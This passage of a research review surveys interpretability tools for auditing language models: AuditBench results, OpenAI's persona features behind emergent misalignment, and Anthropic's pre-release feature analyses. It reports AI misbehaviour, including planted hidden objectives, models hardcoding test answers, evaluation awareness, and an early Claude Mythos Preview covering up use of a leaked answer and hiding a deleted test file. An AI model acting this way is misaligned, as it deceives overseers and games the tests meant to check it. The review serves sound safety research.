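The scoring is also generous, because it allows ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones. An agent that always guessed flattery, self-promotion and emotional attachment, without ever speaking to the model, would be right about three of the 14 behaviours, or 21% of the time. The success rates are useful for comparing tools, but they don't show how often an audit limited to one conclusion would get it right. As in Anthropic's game, they also can't measure false alarms.

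### What the sparse autoencoder tool returned

The tool used Goodfire's public dictionary for the original Llama model and worked in five steps:

1. It ran the altered model on 50 generic prompts.
2. It decomposed the activations at layer 50 into features.
3. It kept the 50 strongest features at each token, along with Goodfire's descriptions of them.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded features that were merely syntactic or otherwise low-level.
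5. Haiku scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, and the tool dropped tokens that scored below 0.4.

The agent received the full list of surviving features in a single call. The tool did not let it choose the prompts, steer with a feature, or compare the list with one from the original Llama.

Each filter could remove something an auditor needs. In Claude 3 Sonnet, three of the five features that mattered most for the basketball answer ranked 70th or lower by strength, so a limit of 50 would have excluded them. The theme filter may discard a token where one revealing feature appears among unrelated ones. But without filtering, the agent couldn't use the lists because they were too long and noisy. The team tried 11 thresholds. Lower ones let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens.

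### Success rates

The best tools used only the target model's inputs and outputs. In each, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned the target's responses to the agent.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
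| Continuing an answer that someone else has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder provided little benefit on any of the four types of target. The same was true of the logit lens, a much simpler tool that converts a middle layer's activation directly into predictions of the next token. The logit lens needs no dictionary, so training one gave no clear advantage on this benchmark.

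The five white-box tools together did best on document-trained models with the lighter concealment training, where their success rate averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with the lighter training. With the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones.

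Activation oracles were among the strongest white-box tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. AuditBench's oracle read layer 40 and gave five answers for each token of the same 50 prompts. On document-trained models with the lighter concealment training, it beat chat alone for eight of the 14 behaviours. The generic prompts therefore can't fully explain why the sparse autoencoder did badly.

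The sparse autoencoder's clearest success was on a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder's lists included features for AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became apparent. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two helper tools. The team had used this model, along with 11 others, to tune its tools, including the 0.4 threshold, so the example may overstate how well the sparse autoencoder performs.

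The leading black-box tool has a weakness of its own. Continuing raw text succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Since all four groups are the same size, its average on transcript-trained models must have been

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%

A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will readily write more of them, but a model trained on transcripts demonstrating the behaviour has no such documents to continue. On transcript-trained models with the stricter concealment training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. The black-box tools' large lead therefore depends on how the model learned the behaviour, and nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a real hidden objective would arise.

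These figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark. An error in the training data for the stricter method had caused some models to add invented user replies to their answers. The team fixed the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. Before the correction, the rate for chat alone was about 37% and the sparse autoencoder was already among the weaker tools, so the error does not explain its poor result.

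### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a tool's output in a single prompt and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the behaviour and judged whether each piece of output would lead an investigator towards it. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

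The agent sometimes barely used its tool. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. This helps explain why adding a helper made such a difference, but low use is less likely to explain the sparse autoencoder's results, because that tool returned all its evidence in one call.

A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of those who read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from them. They found the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, while agents with chat alone found it in 60. Honesty steering often made models falsely report being misaligned. A long list of features could distract the agent too, because it has to decide which features matter without knowing what it is looking for.

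The agent may also see a clue and fail to understand it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which looks like a strong clue to anyone who knows the answer. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Feature 30277 in the open replica of Anthropic's game was hard to interpret for the same reason.

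A simple formula shows how a tool can produce good evidence and still be nearly useless:

gain = (1 − p) u e c − p d

Here p is the success rate with chat alone and u is the share of runs in which the agent uses the tool. For behaviours that chat would miss, e is how often the tool's output contains a clue and c is how often the agent turns that clue into a correct guess. The last term subtracts the successes that the agent loses through distraction, where d is the share of chat's successes lost this way. With p = 0.355 from AuditBench and assumed values of u = 0.9, e = 0.5, c = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the gain is 0.087 − 0.071 = 0.016, or less than two percentage points, even though the tool's output contains a clue half the time.

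A larger dictionary might increase e, but it could also lengthen the list and make distraction more likely. More specific labels, or passages that show when a feature is active, might increase c more. Reconstruction error and interpretability scores measure neither c nor d.

### How far the result extends

The team used an adapter to add each behaviour to Llama and analysed the altered model with a dictionary trained on the original. If the adapter makes the model represent AI regulation more strongly, an existing feature can detect the change. If it adds something the dictionary has no direction for, the change will end up in the reconstruction error or be spread across features with unrelated labels. A developer might get better results by training a new dictionary on the model under audit.

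The adapters may also have made the test easier. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. They cite Minder and colleagues (2025), whose agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. AuditBench's feature lists did not separate the effects of training from features that the prompts would have activated in the original Llama. A list of differences would probably be a better tool, provided the auditor has an earlier version of the model without the problem.

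Some audits may fail because the target model rarely shows its intended behaviour, in which case even an agent with a good clue may be unable to confirm it. The team also released versions of its models based on Qwen3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a preregistered check of 13 of them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the original Qwen had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The Llama models may be better targets, since all of them showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests.

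The main results all come from one 70-billion-parameter model, so they cannot show how results vary with model size. They are still more relevant to frontier models than most of the control experiments, which used models with at most about 8 billion parameters.

### Later tools and stronger agents

Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapters, which make a model describe its own behaviour, on the same benchmark with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapters, 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool, so the sparse autoencoder scored at most 44% in that comparison. The older tools' scores differ from those in the corrected benchmark, so the 59% does not show that the adapters beat raw text completion, which scored 58.0%.

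Introspection adapters became more accurate as the subject model grew. On new behaviours of the kinds used in training, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. However, the adapters often report behaviours that a model does not have. This matters less on AuditBench, where only one of the ten guesses has to be right, but it would be a serious problem in an audit of a model that may have no hidden behaviours.

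Claude Haiku 4.5 may have been too weak to use a list of features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of helper and filters may matter less as agents improve. The experiment on unplanted behaviours by Karvonen and colleagues used a much stronger main agent, Claude Opus 4.8, and a more flexible sparse autoencoder tool. The agent could make five calls, choose up to 32 tokens each time, and see the 15 strongest features at each token. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool. Features still didn't help, and neither did the other two tools, an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder.

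Predicting the effect of a prompt edit is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour, so Opus might still get more out of features on AuditBench than Haiku did. But Haiku's weakness as an investigator is now a less convincing explanation for the features' poor result on AuditBench, particularly since activation oracles helped the weaker agent there but not the stronger one on prompt edits.

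A different way of selecting features may matter more. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a forum post, compares responses in which an open model conceals its behaviour with responses in which it confesses. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of features tested, 43 features still differed. The difference appeared only in the assistant's responses and disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations. Some of the features reflected language patterns that the original model already had. The post is a small study by one person, and its method requires examples of confession, which are rare in the responses of a model trained never to confess. Still, it suggests that a single fixed list of features selected using generic prompts is a poor test of what a dictionary can detect.

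### Secret knowledge and a shared dictionary

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ran a narrower comparison of black-box and white-box tools. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. In one case, the model replies as if the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. A language model then tried to guess the secret from each tool's output. The best methods in all three settings were black-box ones, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model completes it.

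In AuditBench, the same approach gave the agent no advantage until a helper wrote the openings. Agents working alone often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway. The two results are compatible because Cywiński and colleagues compared the techniques without asking an agent to decide how to use them. Together, the results suggest that evaluations with fixed inputs can overrate black-box tools as well as sparse autoencoders.

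Wu and Che's method, which they tested on planted objectives, is meant to make unusual features easier to find. Its second dictionary covers only what the features shared with other models leave unexplained. They worked with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each shared dictionary, or atlas, of 65,536 features on four of the models and held out either Mistral or Qwen to audit. To add the audited model, they kept the shared features and fitted only a new set of directions, so they could reuse the existing labels.

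The atlases left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's, compared with 31% to 53% for the models they were trained on. The second dictionary therefore has to capture much besides any hidden objective, including ordinary differences between model families. The planted objectives still stood out in it, and suppressing each one's mechanism stopped the planted behaviour in both models for all three objectives, without affecting matched control prompts. On Mistral, the ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked the objective first, but a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on two models, did not.

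The method also found a group of features in Qwen that nobody had planted and that lay outside the atlas. They concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Steering along these features changed how often Qwen refused political prompts and how often it used a law-and-order framing, while responses to 100 unrelated control prompts didn't change. Wu and Che caution that the finding is relative to the four reference models and the prompts they used. It doesn't show that Qwen has a hidden objective.

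This is a better use of a dictionary than AuditBench's fixed list, because it gives an auditor a reason to inspect some features before others. But the comparison on Mistral was with other dictionaries, and it measured how highly a feature ranked. It did not test whether an investigator who didn't know the answer could recognise the feature. Applying the method to a frontier model would also require activations from several comparable models on the same text. A developer might get these from its own earlier models, but an outside auditor usually could not.

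## OpenAI traces a misaligned persona in GPT-4o

AuditBench's sparse autoencoder tool listed the features active in an altered model but didn't show which ones the training had changed. OpenAI had already looked for such changes in a production model in June 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared feature activity in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning that made it malicious, a method called *model diffing*. Unlike the teams in Anthropic's auditing game, they already knew what the model was doing wrong and wanted to explain it.

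### Emergent misalignment

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious responses in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training on wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. These failures occurred in specially trained copies of GPT-4o, not in the released model.

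The team measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. A language model graded the responses for intent to harm or control people and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

The dictionary had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. The team trained it on the residual stream halfway through the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. It had about an eighth as many features as OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4, but was trained on more than three times as much data. The paper's list of training settings doesn't include the reconstruction error.

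The search for relevant features had five steps:

1. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and averaged each feature's strength over the tokens.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased across nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
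4. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of responses were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.
5. They read the texts on which these ten features were most active.

The table shows where the ten features ranked in step 2, and where they ranked when the team used examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts:

| Feature | Rank on the test prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
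|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

The toxic persona feature had the strongest steering effect, but nine features with larger increases did not make the final ten. Six of the final ten ranked below 200 by size of increase. The size of a feature's increase is thus a poor guide to its steering effect, and the search relied heavily on steering. Steering required a grader that could recognise the bad behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

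The ranking on fine-tuning data is more encouraging because it doesn't use the misalignment test. The four features with the strongest steering effects were still in the top 100, and a person could read a list of that length. But that person would have to recognise that sarcasm features were a warning sign in a model trained on car advice.

The evidence for the "toxic persona" label is fairly strong. In web text, the feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The team also tested the feature on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Its peak activation distinguished jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a transgressive persona from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

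Another experiment suggests why narrow training has such broad effects. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse on almost all the good-advice ones. One way for a model to get better at giving bad car advice is therefore to take on a generally bad character. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, similarly found that general misalignment achieves a lower training loss than narrow misalignment.

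A single persona doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour, however. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while the feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched a single feature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that the fine-tuned model loses some of its ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

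### Warnings before the behavioural test

The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the fine-tuning domains Wang and colleagues examined. But they had used some of the same misaligned models to find the feature, so this was not an independent test. The behavioural score had already identified these models as misaligned. A feature would be more useful to an auditor if it gave a warning while the behavioural score was still zero, and the researchers report two such cases.

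In one experiment, OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect examples in the fine-tuning data. The misaligned persona feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Incorrect data was enough to cause misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The rise at 5% was an early warning only if those models would eventually have misbehaved; otherwise it was a false alarm.

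The other case was a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating on programming tests. It also scored 0% for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions. More specific behavioural tests showed that this model was more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to sabotage oversight. The feature therefore gave a warning that the main test missed, but a broader set of behavioural tests would have given one too.

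When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers, it soon became somewhat incoherent and gave some malicious replies, even when those answers were harmless. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, so an auditor monitoring only this feature could have overlooked the behaviour. OpenAI's team thinks this is probably a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment.

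### Attribution within a single model

Model diffing needs a version of the model from before the problem appeared, and the features that change most need not cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed both limitations in December 2025. They took several responses by one model to the same prompt and asked which features made a bad response more likely than a good one. For each response, they estimated a feature's contribution at each token of the prompt as

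δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((x − m) · dᵢ)

This adapts the attribution formula used on Claude 3 Sonnet. The gradient of the loss on the response is g, and m is the average of the activation x over many prompts. If x is 2 units above average along dᵢ, and g · dᵢ is −0.2 for the bad response and 0.05 for the good one, the contributions are 0.4 and −0.1, a difference of 0.5. Both responses follow the same prompt, so x is the same for both and only the gradient differs. The method can therefore miss a feature that becomes active only while the model writes its answer.

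The researchers tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health advice and on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of responses for the first and 148 for the second. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activity, and their average effect was larger.

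The same feature ranked first for both malicious advice and excessive validation, a connection an auditor might not have expected. It was most active on heated political argument, and steering with it made responses provocative and aggressive.

This method works well for explaining a failure someone has already seen, because it starts from examples of good and bad responses. An auditor could also use such examples to calculate a simple steering direction without a dictionary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their features with random features and with features chosen by how much their activity changed, but not with such a direction.

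OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, used the same GPT-4o dictionary to study features that had become *less* active after fine-tuning. The largest decrease was in a feature that is strongly active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring it by steering reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept them coherent. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original GPT-4o. A search limited to features that became more active, or to features that can cause misalignment, would therefore have missed an effective remedy.

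### What the dictionary added to a plain difference

An auditor with two versions of a model can simply subtract their average activations. The features break this difference into parts:

x̄′ − x̄ = Σᵢ (f̄ᵢ′ − f̄ᵢ) dᵢ + (ē′ − ē)

The bars denote averages over the test prompts, the primes mark the fine-tuned model, and e is the reconstruction error. The left side is the plain difference. On the right, each feature's change can be labeled and steered separately.

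Controlling the behaviour doesn't require this breakdown. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Soligo and colleagues subtracted average activations on aligned responses from those on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also steers without a dictionary, but subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.

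The dictionary's main contribution was a readable set of hypotheses. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods, but they give no measurements. The idea of a persona also had a simpler source, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from that model, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. OpenAI points out that models such as GPT-4o don't write out any reasoning to read.

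Some evidence suggests that features can outperform a simpler tool at cleaning training data. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) tested this on open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than removing examples chosen by a language model did. This advantage is useful, but it doesn't show whether features explain what went wrong better than a plain difference does.

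### Replications on open models

Outsiders can't examine GPT-4o's activations, but they can repeat the experiment on open models with the datasets, test prompts and graders that OpenAI released. Arditi and Chen (2025) had begun similar work, reported in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, before they learned of OpenAI's. They trained and released dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

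Arditi and Chen calculated the difference between the original and fine-tuned models, then looked for features with similar directions. The relevant features included ones for evil personas, manipulation and sarcasm. Removing ten of them from one layer reduced misalignment significantly but did not eliminate it. The closest match among these features had a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the difference, so it accounts for about 2% of the difference's squared length. They were also surprised by how much the features increased in a model trained on *good* advice, which could cause false alarms.

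Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the replication to four models in August 2026. They compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice from the same domain, so that changes due only to the subject matter would cancel out. They then chose features with suspicious labels from those that had changed most, and steered with them:

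| Subject model | Dictionary size | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 131,000 | 25 | 5 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 29 | 9 | 62% |

The highest rate rises with model size, but the models come from three families and the largest also had a larger dictionary, so size may not be the reason. For Gemma 3, steering produced more misalignment than fine-tuning, which reached at most 35%, but the researchers had tuned the steering strength to maximize misalignment.

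The labels helped identify features that cause misalignment. On the three smaller models, steering with features chosen by label produced an average misalignment rate of 2% to 5%, compared with at most 0.2% for features chosen at random from the same group, whose activity had changed a lot. About four in five of the features chosen by label still failed to cause misalignment. As in GPT-4o, features with larger changes in activity did not necessarily have stronger steering effects.

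How strongly a feature caused misalignment did not predict whether suppressing it would help. Suppressing the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently restore good behaviour in models misaligned by different kinds of bad advice.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most strongly. They found many stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of such documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did cause it, at rates of up to about 10%. An auditor who used a feature to search for harmful training data could therefore find text that fits the theme but would not cause misalignment by itself.

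## Features in the pre-release assessments of Claude models

OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o to misbehave and then studied them. From September 2025, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features on models it was preparing to release. It reports the results in system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that accompany each model. Nobody had planted a problem in these models, so the investigators' findings could not be checked against a known answer.

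Each dictionary came from a snapshot of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Model | Layer | How Anthropic chose features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Middle | Largest changes over post-training, plus informal searches |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Middle | Contrasting sets of transcripts, plus inspection of odd transcripts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About two-thirds deep | Contrasting prompts for a list of concepts |
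| Claude Mythos Preview | About two-thirds deep | Contrasting prompts for a list of concepts, inspection of transcripts, and attribution |

Anthropic gives the size of only one of these dictionaries, Opus 4.5's, which had about 3 million features. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* discusses feature 1,016,802, and *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists feature 1,655,515. If Anthropic numbers its features consecutively, the dictionaries for these two models had at least about 1.0 million and 1.7 million features.

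The only published dictionary size, 3 million features for Opus 4.5, is modest compared with the roughly 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary in 2024. By the coverage rule from the Claude 3 Sonnet study, even if all of Opus 4.5's features were live, a concept would need to occur about once in 3 million tokens to have an even chance of its own feature.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

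A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. This recognition, known as evaluation awareness, was easy to see in Sonnet 4.5, whose outputs often included remarks that a scenario looked like a test. These remarks became more common over post-training, and Anthropic's researchers looked for a matching change in the model's activations.

Researchers compared average feature activations in an early post-training snapshot and in the final model. On tests of misaligned behaviour, the ten features whose activation increased most included several for fake or fictional content. One set of prompts consisted of honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. On these prompts, the largest increase was in a feature for "fake or suspicious content". The researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the feature was not responding to the model's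 own remarks about being tested.

Someone still had to pick the relevant features out of the top-ten lists, which also included features for word fragments and for colons in structured data. People had also replaced the automatic labels of all four features that the team highlighted. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios from Sonnet 4.5's training, so the increase may partly reflect familiarity with that material.

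To test whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers steered against them at every token:

x′ = x − s m v

Here v is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, m is the average length of an activation at that layer, and s sets the strength. They tested ten features this way. They also tested four directions that came from subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The results varied between tests:

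| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions being tested | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8% to 9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Steering against ten random features produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so chance or general damage from steering is unlikely to explain the highest rates. But most of the 14 chosen directions gave rates between 0% and 5%, and one or two bad responses out of 100 are weak evidence for any single direction.

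The steering may also have removed more than evaluation awareness. Anthropic considers whether the directions mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, and thinks this less likely because the features do not seem to encode ethics. But the "fake or suspicious content" feature also promotes the word "fraud", so suppressing it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing as well as to tests.

Unlike setting a feature to zero, this kind of steering pushes the activation in the opposite direction even where the feature was inactive. The researchers therefore also checked whether the features' natural activity predicted behaviour. They collected 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, because the final model mentioned being tested so often that too few other responses remained for the analysis. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features distinguished good from bad behaviour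 only slightly better than chance, so they explain at most a small part of the variation.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but still judged the model very likely to be among the most trustworthy yet released. Transcripts had already shown that the model recognised tests, and Anthropic used steering experiments to estimate how much this affected its behaviour. Anthropic could have made that estimate without the dictionary, since the directions from contrasting prompts had similar effects.

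### The response in later models

The larger consequence was that, for Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training environments it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, including all honeypots. An early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end of training the rates were about the same.

Steering against evaluation awareness increased Opus 4.5's misaligned behaviour only slightly, and only in some tests. Anthropic infers that awareness had less influence on this model, but acknowledges that the directions and tests differed from those used before. The controls also gave less clear results. In the automated audits, random features had similar but weaker effects. In tests of deception and sycophancy, they sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen directions did, and some of the chosen directions made the model behave better.

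In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic no longer relied on features to study the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. It measured that awareness with a tool that describes activations in words, and steered the model using directions derived from contrasting prompts. Inhibiting those directions modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse.

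Later models have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far the effects on behaviour have been modest. Opus 4.8 also mentions this more often than its recent predecessors, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card. Anthropic still kept its overall assessment of alignment risk at "very low". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the assessment underestimates evaluation awareness.

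### Deception features in Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Features were more useful for explaining puzzling transcripts. In one automated audit, an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 searched the web for news about interpretability research. The auditing agent returned fake articles claiming that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model wrote a cheerful summary from what it already knew, without mentioning the articles.

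Anthropic suspected that the omission was a side effect of training the model to ignore prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in search results or other tool outputs. The feature activations supported this, since a feature for prompt injections was active on the fake articles and one for ignoring such attacks was active just before the reply. But a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active, which suggests that the model represented the omission as concealment. The team then searched a random sample of training transcripts for the same features and found the pattern in a number of other cases.

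This is a good use of a dictionary, because it linked one odd transcript to others with a common cause. But the interpretation of the original transcript did not depend on the dictionary. The researchers also used a text-only method, in which the model continued a document analysing the transcript. It often identified the articles as fabricated, and in 12 of 30 analyses it noted that the assistant's silence could be deceptive.

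The Opus 4.5 assessment also shows why an active deception feature should not count as proof of deception. A feature for fraud and deception was often active when a user asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for training call-centre staff. Anthropic could not tell whether the model was checking that the role was acceptable or regarded it as deceptive. Either way, a monitor based on this feature would flag a lot of innocent roleplay.

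The first interpretation of such features in Opus 4.6 was misleading. The model called a tool to solve a maths problem. The tool returned 492, but the model reported that it had returned 491, the correct answer. Features for deception and software bugs were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive.

The team then used a crosscoder, a different type of dictionary, to build an attribution graph, which traces how features at different points influence one another and the output. The graph showed that the model had already calculated an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output when the model wrote its reply. The deception features were active after the model had written 491, apparently when it detected the discrepancy. They correctly indicated that the statement was misleading but had not caused it. Here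 the causal analysis did change the conclusion, from a possible intent to deceive to a conflict between two calculations.

Opus 4.6's features also showed which training environments made the model suspect a test. One class of evaluation-awareness features correctly indicated this suspicion in about one in 1,000 training transcripts. Some of these transcripts came from an environment meant to discourage sycophancy, and others from tasks that the model had concluded were impossible. The model usually wrote that it suspected a test in these cases, so a text search might have found most of them.

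### An episode from Claude Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features for concepts such as cheating, deception and distress to monitor training transcripts on a larger scale than before. The system flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and the team discarded groups where a feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

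A threshold like this produces many flags by design. Each feature would flag about 1% of transcripts resembling the reference set. If the features were independent, monitoring k of them would flag a share of

1 − 0.99ᵏ

With 50 features, that is about 40% of ordinary transcripts. Real features overlap, so the share would be lower, but the later filtering clearly still has to remove many ordinary transcripts. Anthropic presents a few of the episodes this process uncovered, including one in which the model searched a file system for the criteria for grading its work.

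A more serious episode came from an internal coding session with an early version of the model. Someone had told the model not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that number without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval so that the result would not look suspicious. The team compared each step with the active features:

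| What the model did | Active features | Anthropic's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the overly broad search | None of concern | The leak was probably a genuine accident |
| Saw the answer | Cheating, privileged information, "point of no return" | The model recognised what it now had |
| Reasoned that it had not meant to see the answer | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" | The model regarded this as a somewhat disingenuous excuse |
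| Chose the confidence interval | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation | The model was covering up its cheating |

The last interpretation is the most convincing, but it depends least on the features. The model wrote in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone who read this alongside the instructions and search results could recognise the cover-up.

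The features contribute more to the first interpretation, because the text alone can't show whether the broad search was an accident. But this inference relies on features being *inactive*, and another episode suggests that the dictionary lacked at least one relevant concept. The model deleted a test file that its fix had broken and did not mention the deletion in its report. The tool that describes activations in words repeatedly indicated that the model was thinking about how a grader would react, but the team found no feature for this. Anthropic suspects that its dictionary was too small to have learned one.

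The interpretation of the excuse is the least certain. A feature for rationalising theft might be active because the model is making excuses, or because the situation resembles stories about people making excuses. Anthropic reports no steering test for this episode that could help distinguish the two. It says it has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

### Causal tests on Mythos Preview

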